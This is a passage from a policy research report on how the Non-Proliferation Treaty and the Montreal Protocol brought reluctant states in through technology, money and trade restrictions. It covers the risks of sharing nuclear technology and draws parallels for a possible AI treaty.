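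The most direct pressure came from Canada, which had no nuclear weapons and was not a superpower. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States held back because it had so many other interests at stake with its allies. In an AI treaty, the Netherlands or Taiwan might have more freedom than Washington to require customers to join before buying.

### Indonesia and Egypt

The evidence for Indonesia is weaker. Its parliament approved the treaty in a law of 18 December 1978, nine months after the American export law, and the government ratified it in July 1979. That year Indonesia also opened a second American-supplied research reactor, at Yogyakarta. A much larger one followed at Serpong in 1987, under a $50 million contract with a West German company. A slide by nuclear specialists at BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, lists the benefits of treaty membership as equipment, technical information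 and scientific cooperation.

All of this evidence is consistent with Gibbons's argument but does not establish it. Indonesia had obtained its first reactor without the treaty, and a list of benefits drawn up decades later is weak evidence of what ministers wanted in 1978. In *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, a chapter of her book on American nonproliferation policy, Gibbons (2022) puts more weight on US diplomacy and finds that security concerns contributed to the delay.

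Egypt had more to lose by joining, because its neighbour Israel had stayed out of the treaty. Egypt had long refused to ratify unless Israel joined, but it also wanted nuclear power stations. The reactors the United States had promised in 1974 had not arrived, and after 1978 US law required buyers of American reactors to accept the broad safeguards that came with NPT membership. Egypt ratified in February 1981 without Israel, and in June it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

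That sequence is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that reactors mattered. Gibbons finds that domestic economic motives partly explain both Egypt's and Japan's decisions, though she again treats American diplomacy as decisive. Egypt was also drawing closer to Washington after its peace treaty with Israel, and it might have ratified for the sake of that wider relationship. It did not get its power stations, as the government shelved its plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

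### Was it really the technology?

Some states had security reasons to give up nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) notes that the United States tried to prevent the spread of these weapons partly through a worldwide network of alliances. A country under American protection gave up less by renouncing its own bomb, which helps explain why Japan, Italy and South Korea could accept the treaty at all. But all three had been American allies for decades, so American protection does not explain why they ratified in 1975 and 1976. It also does not explain why Indonesia and Egypt ratified, since neither had such a guarantee.

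States may also have joined because they wanted their neighbours to join. According to Gibbons, reciprocity emerged as a driving force when the United Nations asked governments in 1962 why they might accept such a treaty. She describes assurance about neighbours and potential adversaries as the most important benefit of the NPT, though she also credits Article IV with widening early participation. A safer world can be an incentive to sign when two neighbours will each renounce the bomb only if the other does, because neither can then benefit from the other's restraint without renouncing the bomb too. But reciprocity can't explain Egypt's ratification, because Israel had not renounced the bomb.

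In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons argues that the United States used four tools to bring states into the treaty. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, lists them as routine diplomacy, personal requests from national leaders, positive inducements such as civilian nuclear assistance, and coercion. According to Gibbons, states with close ties to the American-led order needed little persuading, while hostile states faced threats. Her explanation overlaps with the technology explanation, since American diplomats offered reactors as an inducement.

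In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Gibbons, Nicholas Miller questioned her claim that coercion was rare. He thought much of her own evidence looked coercive, including the hints to Japan about its nuclear supplies, the pressure on Indonesia and threats to Egypt. Gibbons largely conceded the point and said she might now distinguish between public coercion, which Washington kept for unfriendly states, and private coercion, which it used on friendly ones.

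Another reviewer, Michal Onderco, noted that the book relies mainly on American documents and plays down the role of allies. This is a fair worry because officials in Washington had good reason to record their own efforts as important. O'Mahoney's South Korean case shows how such a record can mislead, although he too relies heavily on American telegrams. Tom Sauer raised a similar doubt about Gibbons's claim that Cuba decided to join in 2002 because it feared an American attack. He pointed out that her source also mentions Cuba's energy shortage and renewed interest in nuclear power.

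Other scholars emphasise the role of the two superpowers. Coe and Vaynman argue that Washington and Moscow colluded to limit the number of nuclear states, and used explicit threats or offers to get countries into the treaty. Verdier thinks that the standard bargain was enough for some states, while others needed "extra compensation or specific threats". The superpowers would then not have had to make the same generous offer to everyone. The theory fits the treaty's origins well and comes closest to what the United States and China would be attempting with AI.

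The cartel explanation fits less well with what happened after 1970. Nixon told his officials not to press anyone and secretly encouraged Japan to wait, which a cartel member would be unlikely to do. Canada was not defending a nuclear monopoly. But the superpowers did cooperate at important moments. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and told the Americans, who pressed the South African government to stop. Such cooperation also made staying out less attractive, because a country could not easily play one superpower off against the other.

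The evidence hardest to reconcile with the technology explanation comes from a 2009 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann. He found that, on average, NPT membership either made no difference to whether a state received civilian nuclear technology or made the state less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. If members did no better than non-members, it is hard to see how technology could have drawn them in.

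O'Mahoney suggests that the states that most feared losing their supplies may have ratified in time, so suppliers never had to carry out their threats. The figures would then show no difference between members and outsiders even if the threats had worked perfectly. This is plausible for Japan and Italy, where the documents record the fear. It is a weaker defence of Article IV as a general promise, because a poor country that joined in the hope of getting a nuclear industry would have gained little, judging by Fuhrmann's averages.

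Most such countries had no realistic prospect of a bomb and gave up little by renouncing it, so modest help from the IAEA with medicine or agriculture could have been enough to persuade them to join. They make up much of the treaty's membership, but we can learn very little from their signatures about whether technology can persuade a capable state to give something up.

### The states the offer did not win

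India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. India had also fought a war with China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Pakistan would not give up nuclear weapons while India kept the option of building them. Both governments valued staying out far more than anything a supplier of reactors could offer.

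In 1974 the United States asked Israel to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities in exchange for American reactors, and Israel backed away from the deal. O'Mahoney suggests that Israel may have wanted to keep inspectors out of Dimona, the site at the centre of its weapons programme.

The United States did not press these states consistently either. In the roundtable on Gibbons's book, Sauer cites the historian Avner Cohen's account of an unwritten understanding in 1969, in which Israel promised not to test a weapon and Nixon agreed to stop urging it to sign the NPT. Ten years later, Washington eased its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help. So the offer of technology failed in these cases, but Washington also chose not to use other means of persuasion it had.

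India eventually gained access to major nuclear sales without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries that had grown out of the London meetings, made safeguards on all nuclear facilities a general condition of such sales. India could not meet this condition and keep its weapons programme. In 2008 the United States pushed the group into exempting India, which agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing.

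Supporters of the waiver could argue that three decades of exclusion had failed to bring India into the treaty, and that some inspections were better than none. Sauer recalls that critics thought the waiver violated at least the spirit of the treaty. Countries such as Japan and Italy had submitted all their nuclear activities to inspection partly to secure their supplies, and now India could buy on the same market while keeping its nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, though China kept selling Pakistan reactors under what Beijing described as an earlier agreement.

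No member left the NPT in protest at the waiver, so the immediate damage was limited. The waiver probably did more harm to future bargains, because it showed that a large enough country could refuse to join and still get the benefit later. A third state with a big market might therefore hold out for a similar waiver from an AI treaty.

### When another supplier asks for less

Placing conditions on supply is also less effective when a customer can buy from someone else. The United States and its allies now largely require their nuclear customers to accept the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors broader access. Gibbons found little evidence that Russia and China do the same. Egypt has refused to accept the protocol, yet by 2021 it had deals with both countries for help with its planned nuclear power station at El Dabaa. Russia's state nuclear company began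 building the first of four reactors there in 2022.

The sale does not break the NPT, since Egypt is a member and accepts the standard safeguards. Egypt might have refused more inspections even if every supplier had insisted on them, because it has long objected to taking on further obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. But Russia offered a reactor without requiring them, so Egypt could get its power station without giving up that objection.

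Gibbons warns that the arrangement could weaken if suppliers who care less about nonproliferation have better technology or offer easier terms. In an AI treaty, the most likely rival suppliers would be the United States and China themselves. If the United States supplied chips only to countries that admitted inspectors, and China supplied them without that condition, a third country could get chips without admitting inspectors.

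## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology help states towards the bomb?

A reactor that helped to bring a state into the NPT could also help it towards a bomb. American officials knew this by 1946, when a government report concluded that nuclear weapons and nuclear energy depended on the same industry and technology. Suppliers shared the technology anyway, and scholars still disagree about how much harm this did. The evidence that ordinary power stations helped states towards a bomb is fairly weak, but it is much stronger for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

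### How a civilian programme can serve a military one

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually getting the explosive material. One option is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. It stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium. Civilian operators do this to reuse the plutonium or reduce waste, but a weapons programme can use the same chemistry.

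The other option is uranium, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. By the time an enrichment plant has made reactor fuel, it has done well over half the work of making weapons-grade uranium, and the same machines can do the rest. A country with such a plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one that buys its fuel abroad.

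Engineers who learn to run a reactor also acquire skills that a weapons programme needs, and a country that buys nuclear equipment finds out which firms make it. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan gained both skills and contacts while working on enrichment centrifuges for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s, and he went home with the centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers.

A civilian programme may also change what a government wants. Its managers may lobby for a weapons project that would bring them money and prestige, and ministers who would never have started one from scratch may be tempted when much of the work is already done. If they do start, they can claim that the sensitive equipment they buy is for civilian use.

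### India's explosion and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided the heavy water that let it run on natural uranium. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but the deals predated IAEA safeguards and no inspector tracked the plutonium. India separated it in its own reprocessing plant, drawing on methods that the United States had made public.

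India maintained that its 1974 test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and so had not broken its promise to Canada. The phrase sounded less absurd then, when both superpowers were testing nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging canals. But Canada had already rejected the argument in 1971, when Prime Minister Trudeau warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian help for any nuclear explosion. The original agreement had not settled what "peaceful" meant, so each government could keep its own interpretation.

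India would probably have tested a nuclear bomb without foreign help, but years later. It had a large scientific community, and China's first test in 1964 had given it a reason to want a bomb. Indian engineers later built a bigger research reactor, Dhruva, largely on their own, but it did not start up until 1985.

After the test, suppliers began to treat reactors differently from the plants that can make bomb material. In guidelines published in 1978, the Nuclear Suppliers Group told its members to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 2011 the group added specific conditions for these exports, including the recipient's membership of the NPT, and told members to avoid handing over the knowledge needed to copy enrichment equipment.

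The United States also pressed other suppliers to cancel particular sales. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists proposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology in the 1970s to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which said they needed it for civilian energy. In every case, the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening the safeguards. Pakistan still got the bomb; in 1978 France backed out of selling it a reprocessing plant, but by then Khan was building centrifuges from the designs he had taken.

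### What the statistics show

India is only one case, but Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, his later book adds that the danger is greatest when an international crisis follows the aid. By then, the aid may have made a bomb cheaper and quicker for the government to build.

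In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig studied a much narrower category that he calls sensitive assistance: help designing and building a weapon, transfers of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that can make such material. He identified six suppliers and twelve recipients, and found that this assistance made proliferation more likely. One of his examples is French help to Israel from 1959 to 1965. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he notes that Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967.

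Four of the twelve recipients (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) now have nuclear weapons. Only six other countries have ever built them. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the assistance because it doesn't account for how badly each government wanted a bomb.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. They found that, since 1972, countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle had been more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle runs from uranium mining through enrichment to the handling of used fuel, so this result is consistent with Kroenig's.

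They also reported that reviewers had little information. Of 1,565 IAEA projects that the US government singled out for review between 1998 and 2006, only 3 per cent came with more than a title. A reviewer can't judge from a title whether a course in uranium chemistry is harmless. Some requests were easier to judge. In 2006 the IAEA's governing board declined to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, of a type well suited to making plutonium for bombs.

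### Did the help or the ambition come first?

A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so recipients could be more likely to pursue weapons even if the help made no difference. Sweden, for example, set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s explicitly to lay the groundwork for a weapon. Suppliers also choose whom to help. France did not pick Israel at random, so Israel's success cannot be credited to French technology alone.

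Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether the help arrived before the weapons programme began. But ministers may have considered a bomb for years before the start date in the dataset. Fuhrmann's result on threatened countries is open to the same doubt, because a country with a dangerous neighbour may build up its nuclear expertise to keep the option of making a weapon.

The governments that most want a bomb may also import the most nuclear technology, so a link between imports and weapons programs doesn't prove that the imports contributed. This selection problem is less serious for the claim that sensitive assistance helps a state finish a bomb, because a reprocessing plant separates plutonium that the state can use in a weapon. It is much harder to show that a training course led a government to decide to build one.

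The statistical results are also fragile. Philipp Bleek, another political scientist, ran models that supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann. In some of them, countries that received civilian help were less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek did not believe help could have this effect and suspected he had left out an important variable. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few decisions about how to code the data can change a result.

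### Why most energy programmes did not lead to weapons

Miller begins with the twenty-eight countries that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Among the countries that did pursue one after 1954, only five had started a nuclear energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to get the bomb.

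The table gives his main comparisons. An energy programme here means at least one power reactor running or under construction.

| Miller's measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
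| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

The apparent link between nuclear power and weapons programmes in the first row rests on few cases, since the percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with an energy programme. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for these differences, Miller estimates that an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 per cent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Countries with a reactor already running have a slightly lower annual risk of starting a weapons programme than all other countries. Miller concedes that events this rare limit what his tests can detect, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

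The second row depends heavily on North Korea, which Miller treats as having no energy programme because it never had a working nuclear power station. If North Korea were counted as having a programme, the success rates would be 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without one.

Miller thinks that energy programmes make a weapons effort technically easier but politically harder. They involve foreign suppliers, large sites and usually inspectors, which give intelligence agencies something to watch. By contrast, Iraq got far with enrichment in the 1980s while American analysts were looking for a power reactor. The third row supports this explanation, although it rests on sixty declassified assessments, and governments may be slower to release those that proved wrong. American analysts were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes, but they overestimated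 them far more often, in 48 per cent of assessments against 15 per cent for countries without them. Even exaggerated suspicion can lead to pressure on a government to stop.

Suppliers can also put pressure on a country with a nuclear energy programme by threatening to withhold fuel. In 2017 thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to soon provide half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

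Sweden planned to use its nuclear energy programme to build a bomb but gave up the idea. Miller says that dependence on the United States was a significant reason, though not the only one. Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and military use of them would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors produced plutonium less suitable for weapons and were subject to American inspections.

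However, Miller's findings do not apply to research reactors such as CIRUS, the one India used. He leaves them out to isolate the effect of generating electricity. Miller's narrower definition also explains part of his disagreement with Fuhrmann, who counts nuclear power agreements with more than twenty countries that never began building a power station.

Few energy programmes have led to weapons, but Miller attributes this largely to governments that feared more would and worked to prevent it. The low rate is therefore not evidence that controls can safely be relaxed. But South Africa, India and Pakistan all used energy programmes to justify plants that then made material for bombs, and Washington waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* predicts that sanctions will become less effective as countries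 find ways around them.

### When help weakens a weapons programme

*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) goes further than Miller, arguing that foreign help can damage a country's ability to build a bomb. It disputes the common assumption that a recipient gets whatever a supplier gives. Much practical knowledge comes only from experience, and suppliers might not pass it on. A badly organised institute may also learn to operate a reactor but nothing else.

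Cooperation also leads states to lose scientists, because those who train abroad meet foreign employers and the best of them may leave for good. Those who return have a reputation to protect, which secret weapons work would ruin because they could not publish it. They are also more willing to criticise their bosses because they know they could find a job elsewhere. Managers may respond by distrusting their best people and encouraging colleagues to inform on them, which harms a project that depends on large teams working together.

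Hymans tests the argument on Yugoslavia under Tito, a case where it should have failed. Yugoslavia received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when controls were light. A 1964 American estimate listed it among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. But the programme collapsed without producing a bomb, which Hymans attributes partly to scientists who complained, lost interest or left.

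Yugoslavia may have been unusually vulnerable to brain drain, because from the 1960s it let its citizens work abroad much more freely than other communist states did. Scientists in a closed country could not have left so easily, however many foreigners they had met. Hymans limits the argument mainly to badly managed programmes in developing countries, and excludes very large countries such as India and China, which can lose many scientists and still have enough. He also acknowledges the counterexample of Khan, who took home what he had learned in the Netherlands. A supplier could not safely count on brain drain to make up for a sensitive export.

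### Does the treaty protect enrichment?

Suppliers can refuse to sell an enrichment plant, but it is less clear whether they can tell an NPT member not to build its own, because Article IV of the treaty does not mention enrichment. Supporters of a broad reading point out that the treaty forbids making weapons but not making fuel. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium under safeguards and remain members in good standing. Miller also reads the article as allowing such plants, though he thinks this helps a state that wants weapons hide its aim.

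Supporters of a narrower reading reply that a member loses the article's protection if it hides a plant or has no plausible civilian use for one. They also point out that a country with one or two reactors can nearly always buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it.

The dispute over Article IV became urgent in 2002, when an exile group revealed that Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that the plant was peaceful and that Article IV entitled it to one. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to report nuclear work. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran continued. The Council did not have to decide what Article IV meant, because it can restrict even lawful activities when it sees a threat to peace.

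The 2015 nuclear deal also left open whether Iran had a legal right to enrich uranium, since it let Iran enrich without the United States conceding that right. Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment for fifteen years and more inspections, and other governments lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025.

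### Paying a state not to build the plant

A supplier can avoid the legal argument by offering a state benefits in return for not using whatever right it has. The state should demand least before the plant exists, when it has spent little on it and employs few people who would fight to keep it. Supplier governments may have to concede much more within a few years, as they did with Iran. In early 2006 Iran was enriching uranium in a single group of 164 centrifuges, and the United States and its European allies wanted it to stop altogether. By 2015 it had installed about 19,000, and the same governments settled for letting it run around 5,000.

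In the 1960s, the United States kept enriched uranium cheap, which gave countries such as Sweden less reason to choose reactors better suited to making weapons plutonium. In later agreements, the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and then Taiwan explicitly promised not to make nuclear fuel in return for civilian nuclear cooperation with the United States. This condition became known as the "Gold Standard". Cleary recounts that soon after news of the Taiwan deal emerged, Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said she disliked the term because it belittled other American agreements.

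These two countries gave up plants they had not yet acquired, and both depended on the United States for their security. In 1976 Henry Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it cancelled the French reprocessing plant, but Prime Minister Bhutto refused. India had tested a nuclear device two years earlier, and aircraft were a poor substitute for a bomb. North Korea had already produced plutonium when it agreed in 1994 to freeze that work in return for two power reactors. Construction of the reactors began in 2002 and stopped the next year, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

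Early buyouts may also lead a country to announce an enrichment project just to be paid for dropping it. Justen saw the same risk in rewards for slowing down AI.

### Choosing what to share

The risk of sharing nuclear technology depended more on what a state could do with it after cooperation ended than on whether the supplier called it civilian. Reactor fuel is relatively safe to share because a power station uses it up and needs more. If the supplier also takes back the used fuel, the plutonium leaves with it. Russia agreed to supply the fuel for Iran's power station at Bushehr and take it back after use, and the station has caused far less alarm than the centrifuges at Natanz. An enrichment plant keeps working after its supplier has left, and people who understand how it works can build another. Negotiators offering AI would face a similar choice between letting a state use a system and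 giving it the means to build its own.

Research reactors and training are hard to classify as either safe or dangerous to share. They have uses in medicine and science, and most countries that received them never sought a bomb, but the CIRUS research reactor produced the plutonium for India's bomb. The risk of sharing them depends more on the details of the deal, including the type of reactor, what happens to the used fuel, and whether inspectors can track it. Canada and the United States left most of those details out of their agreements with India.

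Sharing only fuel leaves the recipient dependent on its suppliers, and a government that fears a cutoff has a legitimate reason to want its own enrichment plant. The IAEA has tried to reduce that fear with a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Countries can use it without renouncing enrichment. But the reserve holds only enough to fuel about one large reactor, so it would not reassure a country with a dozen.

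## How did the Montreal Protocol bring in developing countries such as India and China?

Helping other countries protect the ozone layer carried much less risk than sharing nuclear technology, which could help the recipient build a bomb, and every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. India and China joined only after richer members had promised to pay for the move away from these chemicals. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so the promise of money doesn't fully explain why India and China joined.

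### Why India and China stayed out

The original protocol required members to freeze their CFC production and then halve it. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years before complying, and the treaty offered them technical help in general terms. Many of them saw this offer as little more than a promise, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). India and China refused to join unless industrialised countries paid the full extra cost of giving up CFCs.

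India and China used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, but they had 35 per cent of its people, and their demand for refrigerators was growing fast. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four obeyed the protocol. The richer members therefore needed India and China to join, and on stricter terms than those of 1987.

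China's position was an example of the free-riding Barrett described. A spokesman for its environment agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on making the chemicals because the call to modernise was irresistible.

India's objections were more about fairness and independence. Industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to figures that Pfluger takes partly from *Ozone Diplomacy*, by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. Indian officials thought the countries that had caused the problem should solve it. They also feared India would have to import patented substitutes for chemicals it could make itself. Two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used the chemicals were small or informal, so the government did not know how to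 find them all, let alone convert them to substitutes.

### What the London Amendment offered

Members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the protocol. India and China attended, though they had not joined. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the meeting that two of the countries still outside the protocol had over a third of the world's people. He said there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for such countries (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). The members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and rewrote the terms for developing countries.

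UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) kept the ten-year delay for any developing country using less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. These countries are known as Article 5 parties, and their deadline for ending CFC use became 2010. They had to stay below 0.3 kilograms per person until then, but this barely constrained China. With 1.1 billion people, it could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s.

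The richer members also promised to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra costs of obeying the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the equipment then saves it $200,000 in running costs, its incremental cost is $800,000. The members' list of eligible costs included converting factories, closing them early, retraining workers and paying for patents. The donors' commitment was limited, because applicants had to choose the most cost-effective option and could claim only what a committee had agreed.

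India did not get the outright technology transfer it had asked for, which many manufacturers opposed because they owned the patents. The amendment instead requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reach Article 5 parties quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". This is nearly as vague as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike that treaty, however, the ozone treaty came with a fund that could pay the royalties, so a developing country did not have to rely on a foreign company's generosity.

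The amendment also says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether the money and technology arrive. If they do not, an Article 5 party that has taken all practicable steps can notify the treaty's secretariat that it is unable to comply. The members then decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. The country isn't automatically excused, but joining is less risky because it can ask the other members to relax its obligations if the promised help never comes.

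A new Multilateral Fund would make the payments. Developing countries wanted it to be directly accountable to the treaty's members, while one large prospective donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. Under the compromise, the World Bank and UN agencies would manage projects, overseen by an executive committee of seven Article 5 parties and seven other members. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore set conditions or approve funding alone. This was a modest form of what Justen calls power sharing, and it did not give any country technology that could harm the donors.

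### How much was for India and China?

The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The members agreed that it could grow by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". They did not name India or China in the text, but clearly had mainly those two in mind. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the meeting that Britain would contribute at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the total as up to $240 million, a quarter of it from the United States.

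India's representative said that the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government, and China's representative said much the same. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that both countries joined later, China on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, although Pfluger writes that both signed in June 1990.

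Later in June 1991 the members raised the fund by $40 million to $200 million, as UNEP's *Decision III/22* records. The decision gives no reason, but the increase is half of the extra $80 million and the timing fits China's joining. Making part of the fund depend on new members was sensible because donors did not have to pay for countries that stayed out, and a government considering membership could see that its claims would not have to come out of the existing members' share.

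China probably joined a year earlier than India because more people in China stood to gain. Its environment agency was short of resources, and running the fund's projects would bring it training and influence over industry. Chinese scientists had also been urging the government to take the problem seriously since at least 1986. India's environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, and its scientists preferred to work on local pollution.

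### From application to closed factory

The fund's largest grants paid for closing the factories that made the chemicals, such as India's CFC plants. Applications for these grants began with a national plan, which the executive committee had to approve. In India's case, the World Bank then worked with the government on a proposal to end production. Because the claim was far above $500,000, the committee itself had to decide on it.

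In 1999 the committee agreed to pay India $82 million. The money would compensate CFC producers for losses from keeping to annual production ceilings agreed by the committee and the Indian government, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. The Indian government described the sum as the total available to it for ending production, so the producers could not claim more later. By mid-2000 India was chairing the committee, according to ACHR News' *India to get $82 million to phase out cfc's* (2000).

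Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) reported that India's $82 million grant would be spread over ten years. The government gave each producer a quota within the national ceiling, which fell towards zero by 2010. The project, listed in the World Bank's records as *India* (2001), also involved an independent audit of production. Each new instalment depended on evidence that India had stayed within the previous limit. If the government had taken the money and kept the factories running, it would soon have lost the rest of the grant. Paying the full grant on signature would not have offered this protection.

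India stopped making CFCs in August 2008, about seventeen months early, except for small amounts for asthma inhalers. The early finish suggests that the ceilings were not very hard to meet by then. It may also mean that the committee paid for some closures that cheaper substitutes would have caused anyway, though an audit of factory output could not show whether this happened.

Paying to close factories can encourage companies to build them, so the committee refused to pay for any production capacity installed after 25 July 1995. This resembles the earlier idea of basing AI payments on the chips a country owned before negotiations began, except that this cut-off came five years after the London meeting. The treaty created a similar incentive by basing each Article 5 party's later CFC cuts on its average use from 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more in those years could also use more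 afterwards.

### Did the money or the trade restrictions bring countries in?

From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. From 1 January 1993, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also had to ban imports from those countries of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country outside the treaty from all these bans if they found that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

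This threat was credible because members already dominated the market. Tolba said in 1990 that the 60 members accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Members would lose few customers by cutting off outsiders, while an outsider would lose most of its suppliers and export markets. The threat grew stronger with every country that joined.

The trade restrictions alone did not persuade India and China to join. The 1987 treaty included the ban on imports from non-members, and the ban had been in force for almost six months when the two countries came to the London meeting still asking for money. But 23 developing countries that qualified for the fund, including Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria, had joined by then without waiting for a firm commitment of help. They may have expected help later because of hints in the 1987 text.

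The dates when other countries joined also suggest that trade mattered. The table leaves out successor states such as Croatia and Slovakia, which inherited their membership.

| Year | New members | Changes that could have influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 14 | Import ban begins; members agree on the fund |
| 1991 | 9 | Fund begins work |
| 1992 | 21 | Last year before the export ban |
| 1993 | 31 | Export ban begins |

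Many countries joined just before and after the export ban. If money had been the main attraction for most of them, more might have joined in 1991. Many of those that joined around the time of the ban were small and made no CFCs, so they needed imports to keep existing refrigerators and air conditioners running. However, the fund took time to approve projects, and some governments may have waited to see it working. The dates alone don't show whether the ban or this waiting explains the timing.

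Pfluger concludes that side payments mattered most for both India and China, although he says India joined partly to avoid trade sanctions. He relies on earlier published studies rather than government archives, so his evidence about motives is weaker than O'Mahoney's on the nuclear treaty. But his account of Chinese industry helps explain how money and trade worked together. Companies that exported refrigerators had to switch to substitutes to keep their foreign customers. The foam industry sold mostly within China and did not face that pressure, so it needed the fund's money to change.

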